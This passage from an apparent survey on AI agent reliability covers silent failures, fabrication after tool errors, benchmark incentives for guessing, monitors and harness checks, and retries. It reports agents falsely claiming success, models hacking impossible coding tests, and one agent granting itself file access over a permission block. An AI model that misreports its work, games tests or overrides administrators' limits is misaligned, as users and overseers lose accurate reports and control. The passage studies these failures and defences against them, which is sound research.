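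Wu describes 22 incidents between April and June 2026 in which the system failed while every automatic indicator showed it was healthy. Four were fail-plausible, five came from errors that one part of the system suppressed or passed on without their cause, and eight came from forgotten steps or broken diagnostic tools. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, which was silent in the strict sense, the agent had written its notes into a file that happened to control the system, and the owner then received no reply to any message.

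A person reading the output noticed about 70% of the incidents, although the system had 4,286 tests and 827 other checks. Wu audited 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, while those added afterwards would block 13 from recurring. These figures understate how well the tests work, because an error that a test catches never becomes an incident.

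The evidence comes from one system, and Wu acknowledges its weaknesses. Wu and the AI model Claude operate the system and also classified the incidents, with no independent reviewer. Claude drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The owner was unusually attentive, so people may notice less in other systems, and failures that nobody has noticed yet are missing. One of the four incidents involved ordinary code, although Wu considers fail-plausible behaviour specific to language models. When a model call failed, a fallback sent leftover headings as the weekly review and recorded that a model had written it. Shore's function that quietly returned 10 connections did something similar on a smaller scale.

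In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat tested an agent on 18 astrophysics tasks. When the agent had only one attempt at each task, its main failure was code that ran without errors but produced believable, inaccurate results.

Public bug reports probably include too few cases of AI agents falsely reporting success. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) collected 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. Most concerned tools, interfaces and infrastructure, while research papers put more emphasis on planning and reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that the difference may partly reflect what people can observe and report. A false success, unlike a broken connection, produces no error message that a user can paste into a report. Even when a fault is reported, weak error handling and sparse logs often hide its cause, according to *Characterizing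 Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), which examined 385 faults.

### Why agents don't signal failure

Unlike a fail-fast program's signal, an agent's closing message usually isn't the result of a check. The model generates "your refund has been processed" the same way it generates the rest of its text, and can do so even if no refund exists. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success, it reasoned for 1,274 characters on average, compared with 486 for the other models. Advani found that it mostly explained why the action should have worked instead of looking up whether it had.

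Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring makes this worse. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a model that always guesses outranks an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Developers compete on these rankings and train their models to do well on them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can repair software. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer with minor errors.

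Agents face a slightly different incentive on tau2-bench. An agent that hands a difficult case to a person scores zero unless a hand-over was the right outcome, while one that keeps trying may succeed. If it fails, it scores zero whether or not it admits this. The benchmark therefore rewards persistence but neither rewards nor penalizes false claims of success. Other parts of training may reward them. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on people's preferences rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. If developers used a judge like those in Advani's test to grade training runs, false successes would often score higher than honest failures.

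Kalai and colleagues propose to state a *confidence target* in the instructions of existing benchmarks. With a target of *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer that is correct with probability *p* then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% sure.

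This is another form of the trade-off between stopping and producing a wrong result. In the invoice example, a wrong payment cost €1,000 and a stop cost €10, so paying is worthwhile only if the program is more than 99% sure. A benchmark for such a program would have to deduct 99 points per wrong payment. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties based on real harm would be impractical, because the harm depends on the user and the application. They think telling the model the confidence target matters more than getting that target exactly right.

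They argue from incentives and don't report an experiment that compares models trained under the two kinds of scoring. Scoring also can't be the whole explanation, because all eight models in Advani's corpus faced the same benchmark, yet one hid 13% of its failures and another 79%. How developers train their models must also matter a good deal.

### Training agents to report their own failures

Developers could also keep the benchmarks as they are and train agents to report their work accurately. After each task, the agent would answer a separate question about whether it had completed the task, and the reward for that answer would depend only on its accuracy. An agent that accurately reported failure would then earn as much for its report as one that accurately reported success.

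Under a suitable scoring rule, an agent gets the highest average score by reporting its actual confidence. For example, an agent could report the probability *r* that the task is done and score 1 − (*r* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the task is done and 0 if it isn't. An agent that is 70% sure then scores 0.79 on average if it reports 0.7, 0.75 if it reports 0.5, and 0.70 if it claims certainty. The rule also discourages agents from reporting failure after every task to be safe.

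In a simulation such as tau2-bench, a program can nearly always determine *y* by comparing the records. In real work, *y* is harder to determine, and a checker will miss some false claims. Suppose a false claim scores 1 point if the checker misses it and loses *P* points if the checker catches it, while an admission of failure scores 0. If the checker catches a share *h* of false claims, admitting failure scores higher on average only if *P* is greater than (1 − *h*)/*h*. For a detector that catches 72%, a penalty of 0.4 is enough. For a judge that catches 16%, the penalty has to exceed 5, which makes false alarms very harmful because each one punishes an agent that told the truth. Training against a detector that relies on wording may also teach the agent to reword its false claims.

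Such training can prevent only false reports that the agent could know are false. If a broken search tool returns an empty list of flights, the agent may sincerely report that there are none.

Researchers already ask similar questions of models that have had no special training to answer them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) includes a test that asks a model whether its last answer contained inaccuracies or left out key facts. Another prompt then sorts the replies into those that admit the problem, those that stand by the answer, and those that avoid the question. A model that stands by its answer hasn't confessed, even if it adds that the answer followed its policies. One could ask an agent about its actions in the same way, and its replies would be easier to verify because actions leave records.

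### What system cards measure

Developers publish *system cards*, reports on how a new model performed in their tests, and some of these tests come close to measuring false success. One gives the model coding problems that have no honest solution. The model can then report that it is stuck or *hack* the test by making its solution look successful without solving the problem. According to *Section 4a*, a digest of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model hacked 37.5% of these problems, or 20.0% if the prompt discouraged hacking. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, the same kind of prompt reduced Mythos Preview's hacking to 3.8%, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6.

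An impossible problem makes a good test because any apparent success must be false, so the solution needs no independent check. But because the problems are impossible, the percentages don't show how often the model makes false claims in ordinary work, where most tasks are possible. A hack also isn't quite the same as a false claim, because a model can rig a test and then tell the user it did so. The drop from 37.5% to 20.0% does suggest that part of the behaviour depends on instructions, which a company can add without retraining the model.

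The same digest reports a score of 10 out of 10 for honesty in coding work under one set of instructions. This score is hard to compare with the 37.5% because it doesn't measure how many failed tasks the model reported as done. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the card of a later Anthropic model, thezvi finds that honesty improved, especially in agent tasks. He also notes weaker resistance to *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads, and suspects that Anthropic dropped some training on these because it encouraged dishonesty. If that is right, developers may have to accept weaker protection against attackers to get more reliable reports to users.

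## Tool errors: what agents do with them and who decides to stop

Even an agent trained to report honestly passes on tool errors it doesn't notice. To measure how often this happens, researchers break the tools on purpose and compare the agent's final message with the right answer. This is the same kind of fault injection engineers used on the Delta-4 controllers.

### Nine faults and four agents

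*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a test environment with real files and databases, a small web server and a restricted command line. Agents operate it through eight tools. There are 30 tasks, and the minimum number of tool calls per task ranges from two to seven. Every task has a known answer and a second route to it, so an agent can still succeed when the first route fails.

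In each faulted run, the fault occurs on the first call that matches a target chosen in advance. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, each retry has a 50% chance of working. The other six fault types persist: a denied permission, a missing login, a missing file, garbled output, a program that ends with an error code, and *partial success*, in which the tool returns only some of the rows, or altered numbers, and reports no error.

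The experiment tested four models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. Each model attempted every task three times under each fault that could apply to that task, which gave 2,100 faulted runs. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the right one and sorted the runs into correct answers, fabrications (wrong or unsupported values stated as fact) and honest failures. The honest failures include runs that gave no answer, even though those runs didn't report a failure.

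| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 23% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 28% |

Recovering well and failing honestly are different abilities. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. The last column excludes honest failures, so it shows how reliable an agent's answers are when it gives one.

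The type of fault also made a large difference:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program ends with an error code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
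| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one partial success, an agent had to add up revenue. The tool returned half of the rows, and the agent reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows" when the right answer was $48,750. The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the danger of such data, because Kaynar and colleagues counted every run, including those in which the fault had no effect. The fault occurred in 307 of the 324 runs in this row and changed the data in only 223. If all of the roughly 124 fabrications happened in those 223 runs, the rate in those runs was 56%.

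Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more for fabrication than the model does. This holds in their data, where fault type explains 6.1% of the variation and the model explains 3.8%, but both shares are small. The comparison also depends on which models and faults they chose. If they had tested four models of similar ability, the model would probably have explained less.

### Why a plausible result is worse than an error

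In the runs with persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or never. This doesn't fit the expectation that agents fabricate under pressure, after retrying a broken tool until they have few steps left. It doesn't prove that retrying makes agents honest, because the group that retried least includes all the runs in which nothing visibly failed. With partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those ended in a fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues use the term *silent ingestion* for this behavior, in which the agent accepts the bad data on first contact and builds its answer on them.

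To separate the content of a tool's reply from everything else, they repeated 27 of the tasks with the fault in the same place each time and changed only what the tool returned:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no warning | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

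The explicit refusal led to fewer fabrications and more correct answers, while the share of honest failures hardly changed. Presumably, agents looked for the second route once they knew the first was closed. The size of the effect depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none after a refusal, while Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell only from 37% to 33%.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked for values that only one tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made that tool return something unusable every time. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was told to base its answer on the tool's result. They counted an answer as dishonest if it made up a value or a reason for withholding one. The model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but had replaced the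 value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the answers were dishonest. The rate was 23.3% when the value was unreadable.

In this experiment, truncated replies led to dishonest answers in only 3.5% of cases, although partial data were the worst fault in the other study. The two faults are quite different. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, so the model could see that the value was missing. Half a table of revenue, however, looks complete unless something states how many rows there should be.

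In a third experiment, Kraishan (2026, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks to measure whether agents notice a fault at all. Agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be due to chance.

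When a tool fails loudly, the agent is therefore more likely to be honest, and often more likely to succeed. Tool developers can make tools fail this way without changing the model. A search tool that returns 50 of 100 matching rows can include the total of 100, and a tool that can't apply a filter can return an error instead of unfiltered data. Both changes apply Gray's fail-fast rule, with the agent receiving the signal.

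An agent might not stop after a loud error, however. In their main experiment, Kaynar and colleagues prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this block, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a denied permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could give itself access. That is useful if the permission was set by mistake. But if an administrator had set it deliberately, the agent would have overridden the administrator's decision, and the experiment would still have counted the run as a success.

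### Instructions, reasoning and a monitor

Telling agents to be honest helps mainly with errors they can see. Kaynar and colleagues added a short instruction to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of all faulted runs, and correct answers barely changed. After a denied permission, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%, but with partial data it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that mistakes half of the rows for all of them doesn't know that there is missing data to report.

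When the agents chose each action without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and with partial data from 38% to 52%. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures. Writing out a thought such as "this result looks incomplete" seems to give the agent a chance to catch the fault.

Kraishan found something that looks like the opposite. Models built for long reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family, but they changed their next action more often and recovered equally often. However, Kraishan compared different models, whereas the other study took reasoning away from the same agents. Kraishan also counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, so a reasoning model that spotted a wrong value and worked around it without saying so would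 count as having missed it. The study compared only three pairs of models, so the result may not hold for others.

Asking agents to check each result had no measurable effect in Kraishan's trials. Detection of plausible wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sethi and colleagues got much better results by requiring the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and by listing what counts as a failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. They fell only to between 4.5% and 6.5% when the instructions asked the model to verify the result but didn't require that line. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard instructions of nine agent frameworks, and none tells the model what to do when a tool fails, so the line may help partly because it makes failure an acceptable answer.

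The harness can also find the line with a simple text search and use it as a signal. More than 99.6% of the answers marked "FAILED" were honest. Both the improvement and the signal depend on faults that a careful reader can recognise, such as a blank or "[REDACTED]". Every tool call in the experiment failed, so it couldn't measure how often the line leads a model to reject a good result.

The last remedy that Kaynar and colleagues tried was a monitor, a second and stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that watched the agent's steps. Once an error had appeared, it could send the agent advice, such as to stop repeating a call that would never work. Before the agent submitted its answer, four checks ran:

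1. A program looks for the answer's main values in the tools' output and objects if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no value that a program can check, the agent has to restate it.
3. For totals, averages and counts, a program repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved.
4. The monitor judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

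An objection sends the answer back to the agent, which may revise it once. In an earlier version, the monitor only had to judge whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and only 46 were to wrong ones, which is consistent with language models' poor record of judging false success.

The new version raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. It helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs the monitor never acted, because it started only after an error and none occurred. Checks in code can't help much either. The $32,000 is the sum of the rows the agent received, so a program that repeats the addition gets the same total, just as Ben's wrong balance matched its checksum.

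### APIs that answer a different question

Most tools work by calling an *API*, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi probed 15 public research APIs, such as catalogues of genes, molecules and scientific articles, to test how often a mistaken request gets a plausible reply.

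Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one filter with a slightly wrong name. They returned the total number of records instead of the number that matched, along with the status code for success. The molecule database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. Six of the 14 APIs that Dip and colleagues could test for this returned fewer records than requested without an error, and three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one such *silent API failure*. In the taxonomy's terms these are unsignaled content failures, and the fault that activates them is often the agent's own mistake.

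*SilentProbe* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in commercial APIs and calls the ignored filter a *silent drop*. It also describes a *semantic downgrade*, in which the caller weakens its own request to fit the terms in the API's documentation. For example, an agent that needs samples from patients under 40 might find no age filter and request all adult samples instead. The API then answers the weaker request correctly, so the error is in the request, not the response.

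### Checking a count without knowing the right answer

A wrong count of 120 looks like a right one, so a harness can't detect it by reading the reply. Dip and colleagues instead have the harness ask further questions whose answers must fit together. Suppose a catalogue holds 400 tissue samples. Of these, 120 passed quality control, and 45 of the 120 are tumour samples. An agent asks how many samples passed and are tumours, but it misnames the second filter and the API ignores it. The harness then works as follows:

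1. It receives the API's answer for "passed and tumour", which is 120 instead of 45.
2. It asks for "passed and not tumour". The right answer is 75, but the API ignores the filter again and returns 120.
3. It asks for "passed" alone and gets 120.
4. Every sample that passed is either a tumour sample or not, so the first two numbers must add up to the third. They add up to 240, so at least one answer is wrong.

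In general, if *C* is one condition of a request and *R* stands for the rest, the counts must satisfy

*N*(*R* and *C*) + *N*(*R* and not *C*) = *N*(*R*).

The harness has to test every condition. If it had tested only the quality filter, it would have sent the queries "not passed and tumour", which returns 280 because the API ignores "tumour", and "tumour" alone, which returns all 400. Since 120 + 280 = 400, the wrong count of 120 would have passed the test. Testing each condition takes two extra requests but no extra call to a language model.

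If the check fails, the harness repeats it once. If it fails again, the harness removes the number from the reply before the agent sees it. It adds a note that the count failed a consistency check and that the agent should ask in a different way or answer that the count can't be determined. The harness also rejects any final count that hasn't passed the check, and after two rejections it answers that the count can't be determined. A count passes only if it comes from a request with at least as many conditions as any other in the run. Otherwise the agent could ask for "passed" alone and submit the 120, which is consistent.

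### Who decides

Dip and colleagues compared this arrangement with others on 36 counting tasks, using a simulated API that returned wrong counts in six ways. They ran seven openly available models, including Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b:

| What the harness does | Wrong answers with a faulty API | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers with a working API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32% and 87% | 84.9% |
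| Warns the agent that the count failed the check | 70.1% | 19% and 87% | 86.3% |
| Warns, and the instructions allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% and 59% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count | 1.7% | 0% and 4% | 84.9% |

The same check produced the warning and the withholding, so the difference lies in who acted on its result. The agents noticed the warning. In an earlier version of the experiment, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. They still gave the number, as one would expect of models whose training and benchmarks reward guessing over admitting they don't know. Permission to abstain changed this for some models, but when agents had that permission and no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

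When a language model judged each count from the reply alone, 71.7% of answers were wrong if it only advised the agent, and 70.8% were wrong if the harness blocked the counts the model rejected. When the model also had the results of the extra requests, 71.2% of answers were still wrong with advice alone, but only 6.1% were wrong with blocking. A large reduction in errors required both the extra evidence and a harness that acted on the model's judgment.

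Hiding the failed count also matters. In one variant, the harness rejected unchecked answers but left the failed count visible. The seven models then gave wrong answers in 8.8% of faulted runs, about five times as often as when the harness withheld the count. About half of those wrong answers came from agents that kept sending other requests until one passed the check, then reported the count from that request.

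Dip and colleagues later added three OpenAI models:

| Wrong answers with a faulty API | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| The model runs the check itself | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning and leave to abstain | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| The harness withholds the count | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Stronger models evidently also need evidence of an error, because even a very capable model can't tell from a wrong count alone that it is wrong. Sol gave the most wrong answers without a guard, and was also the model that took warnings seriously. When the models ran the check themselves, their share of correct answers with a working API fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, which suggests that they refused to answer most of the time. With the harness in charge of the check, the share was 98.1%.

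These three models all come from one company. They ran on an internal platform at the biotechnology firm Genentech, whose policy prevents the release of the logs, so outsiders cannot recount the results. The simulated faults also favor the method, since five of the six are the kind the check was designed to catch. The sixth makes the API ignore "not", which breaks the harness's extra requests even though the agent's count may be right. Most of the correct answers that unguarded agents gave under faults probably come from this fault, and withholding answers removes nearly all of them.

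In tests on nine real APIs, Dip and colleagues gave the agents documentation with one wrong filter name. Without a guard, the seven open models answered wrongly in 89.8% of runs and correctly in 3.5%. With the full guard, 21.3% of answers were wrong and 69.5% correct. Almost all of this gain came from a much simpler check, which compares the request with the API's published list of parameters and rejects any unknown name. Used alone, this check left 21.0% of answers wrong. It returns an error message where the API would have ignored the filter, and agents that received the message often found the right filter. An explicit refusal produced the same shift from fabricated to correct answers in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues.

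The simple check also can't find mistakes in several of these APIs, where the filter is part of the search text and not in a list of parameters. Nor can it detect a correct name with a wrong value. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the wrong date format, all the answers that passed this check were wrong. A further test changed the filter's value and looked for a change in the count. With that test, wrong answers fell to 20.0% of runs, but only 2.9% of runs gave a correct answer, and in 77.1% the agent gave no count.

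### Fewer wrong answers, fewer answers

Under the simulated faults, withholding nearly always ends in *abstention*: the agent declined to give a count in 95.8% of runs. How much this costs overall depends on how often the API is faulty. Dip and colleagues therefore combined their results for working and faulty APIs. They compared the share of answers that were wrong with the *answer rate*, the share of tasks on which the agent gave an answer. If one call in four meets a fault, 100 tasks come out roughly like this:

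| Arrangement | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 90 | 68 | 22 | 24.6% |
| A judge with the check's results advises the agent | 91 | 69 | 22 | 24.0% |
| The harness repairs the count | 80 | 77 | 3 | 3.9% |
| The harness withholds the count | 67 | 64 | 2 | 3.3% |

Compared with no guard, withholding gives up about three or four correct answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. The two wrong answers that remain come mostly from tasks with a working API, where the agent made its own mistake. By the decision rule for the invoices, withholding beats no guard in the simulation when the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the value of a correct one. With the guard, a faulted run took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2, and the models processed nearly three times as much text.

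Repair looks even better in the table. Under repair, the harness recalculates a failed count by another method and releases the result if that method passes its own check. On the faults its designers had in mind, it recovered the right count in 57.3% of runs. A user would prefer repair to withholding the count unless a wrong answer did more than about 44 times as much harm as a correct one did good.

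The order changes with unfamiliar faults. Dip and colleagues wrote six new fault types after they had finished the method, and ran the harness on 216 cases without a model. Repair released 102 wrong counts and 79 correct ones, while withholding released 53 wrong and 41 correct. Repair's wrong counts included 49 labelled "verified", which are worse than unlabelled errors because the user has less reason to doubt them. When the fault was that part of the database didn't respond in time, 16 of 36 counts were right with no guard, but only two were right with repair.

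### What the check misses

The count check tests whether the API's answers agree with one another, so it misses any error that the API makes consistently. Suppose the agent filters for samples from "batch_1", and the API also includes "batch_10" and "batch_11" because they begin with the same characters. Of the 120 samples that passed quality control, 30 are from batch 1 and 25 from batches 10 and 11. The API returns 55 for "passed and batch_1" and 65 for "passed and not batch_1". These add up to 120, so the harness releases 55 instead of 30. Two of the six new fault types escaped the check in a similar way, one always and the other in more than half of cases. They account for all 53 wrong counts that the harness released under withholding.

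Dip and colleagues also built an API that inflated every count but answered the harness's extra requests so that the sums still worked. The check caught 2.8% of its answers. Deliberate deception like this is an extreme case, but it shows the method's limit, because only an independent source can expose a source whose errors are consistent with each other.

The count check also misses mistakes that agents make before the API receives a request. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers that guarded agents had given on real APIs where filters go into the search text. The count check would have caught eight. In 14 cases the agent had left out a condition, and in 38 it had sent a consistent request for something else, such as plain words in place of a proper filter. As in the semantic downgrade, these agents received a true answer to a different question.

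The check can also raise false alarms, because the two counts add up to the total only if every record is counted as either meeting the condition or not. If 45 of the 120 samples are tumours, 70 are not and five have no entry, an API may leave those five out of both counts. The counts then add up to 115, which triggers the alarm although 45 is correct. The counts may also not add up if the database changes between the two requests. The check held on all 25 live requests that the team tried, but that is a small sample.

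Many tools' replies contain no exact sum to check. For these, the harness learns patterns from earlier replies, such as that a price is always above zero. A free item would break this pattern even though its price is correct. Dip and colleagues therefore have the harness withhold a value only if it fails an exact check, and just warn the agent if it breaks a learned pattern. Even a warning can do harm when it is wrong. On a benchmark where only learned patterns were available, the full method solved 52.5% of the tasks when the tools worked, compared with 57.1% for another method that also only warned.

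### In what sense a guarded agent is fail-silent

A model alone is far from fail-silent, but a model with a harness that withholds failed counts comes fairly close on some tasks. This arrangement resembles the version of Delta-4 in which only the controller between each computer and the network was fail-silent.

How close it comes can be expressed as assumption coverage, here the share of failures in which the agent gives no wrong count. The results of Dip and colleagues imply these figures:

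| | Correct | Wrong | No count | Assumption coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known faults, no guard | 16.4% | 74.0% | 9.6% | 11% |
| Known faults, count withheld | 2.4% | 1.7% | 95.8% | 98% |
| New faults, no guard | 38.9% | 61.1% | 0% | 0% |
| New faults, count withheld | 19.0% | 24.5% | 56.5% | 70% |

The last two rows come from the runs without a model. The drop from 98% to 70% shows why the coverage of any guard should not be estimated from the faults its designers thought of. Controllers with duplicated hardware reached 99.55% coverage in the Delta-4 tests, where the designers also chose the injected faults. A self-checking pair compares two separate calculations, whereas the count check sends three queries to the same API, which explains much of the difference.

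Unlike a fail-silent node, a guarded agent tells the user that the count can't be determined, so nobody has to infer the failure from a missing message. It also doesn't stop, because the harness withholds only one number and the agent can still ask in another way or finish the rest of the task. This confines the error to the smallest possible scope, as Lindsay recommended for databases.

The promise now depends on the harness, which can also fail silently. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model rejected a setting that the harness sent with every request. The harness suppressed the error, so every task failed after a single model call, while the log looked plausible. In another case, the part of an agent that should have saved new memories never ran. An evaluation on 50 tasks found that memory had no significant effect, and the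 team discovered only later that the memory store had never grown. The paper recommends that a harness fail loudly on any error within a task and check that each task makes a minimum number of model calls. A harness that enforces checks needs similar tests, because a count check that never runs looks the same as one that never finds a problem.

The promise also covers only some of what agents do. Dip and colleagues classified 84 operations in the documentation of 13 public APIs and found that 61 allow an exact check. These include all 43 searches and lists, but only five of the 16 operations that look up a single record and none of the five that change data. A harness could check a change by reading the record back afterwards, but the team proposed this without testing it. With the present guard, an agent could therefore withhold a doubtful count of available flights but still report a booking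 that the airline's system had accepted and never saved.

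## Recovery for agents: retries, replicas and undo

When a harness withholds a doubtful result, the task still has to be finished. Classical systems can usually retry the failed operation, switch to a replica, or go back to saved data that the failure didn't damage. Agents have some version of each method, but so far none works as well for them as it does for processors and databases.

### Running the agent again

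Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software disappear on a second attempt, and in his small experiment 131 of 132 did. Researchers can test whether this holds for agents by giving an agent the same task several times, with a fresh start each time. Retrying helps only with tasks that the agent solves on some attempts but not others.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had agents attempt 500 software repairs ten times each. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 professional tasks, and Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 short desktop tasks. The results for five attempts look like this:

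| Agent | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once | Solved every time | First failures that four more attempts would clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software repairs | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 28% |
| Devstral-2, software repairs | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, professional tasks | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop tasks | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 6% |

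The last column follows from the first two. Devstral-2 fails on 36.5% of first attempts, and four more attempts solve another 12.7% of the tasks, which is 35% of those failures. If all tasks were equally hard for the model, it would solve 99.4% of them at least once in five attempts and only 10% on all five. The real figures are so different because it solves some tasks almost always and others almost never.

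GPT-6 Astra is the most successful agent in the table and gains the least from retries. It solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Gray expected testing to remove the Bohrbugs, which cause a failure every time, and leave the intermittent Heisenbugs. Astra seems to show the opposite pattern, since almost all its remaining failures recur.

That may not hold for longer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of hard command-line tasks, Sediqin and colleagues found that 27 to 42% of tasks changed between pass and fail over five runs, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of the 66 tasks on its first run but failed 21 of those 43 at least once over the five runs. Five runs give only a rough estimate of this variation. Sonnet's results varied on 25% of tasks in one set of runs and on 46% in another, which used 50 tasks drawn from the same 87.

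Inconsistency is a problem even if nobody retries. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that users lose trust in an agent that approves a request one day and denies the same request the next.

Tiny differences can decide whether a run succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B had to change a part of Django, a toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens (pieces of text) were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model acted on an assumption about which file to change and inserted the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and made the right change. The model's randomness setting was zero in both runs, but the software that runs large models still introduces small variations. Setting randomness to zero can also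 lower an agent's success rate, which fell from 31.4% to 20.4% for DeepSWE in one harness.

Other failures start with the instructions, and repeating the attempt doesn't make those any clearer. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, compared retries with better instructions on desktop tasks:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
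| One attempt, original instructions | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it had failed | 64.5% | 73.2% | 62.3% |
| One attempt, clarified instructions | 68.1% | 73.1% | 55.5% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 73.0% | 77.4% | 72.7% |

GPT-5 did better with one attempt at clear instructions than with several at unclear ones, while Kimi gained more from the retries. The clarifications came from the program that checks the results. Real work has no such program, but a user could supply much of the same information if the agent asked.

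All these figures apply only when failed attempts are detected. Gray's processes signaled their failures, so a retry started automatically. In the tests by Sediqin and colleagues, agents falsely claimed to have completed between 17 and 55 of 97 professional tasks, although about half of the claims in the worst case were milder exaggerations. A harness that retries only when the agent admits failure would accept all of these claims. If a harness detected half of Devstral-2's failures, retries would raise the success rate to at most about 70%, instead of 76%.

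### Several versions and a vote

Voting can't correct a mistake in a program that all the replicas run, so Chen and Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The system runs all the versions and uses the result that most of them return. This works well only if the teams make different mistakes.

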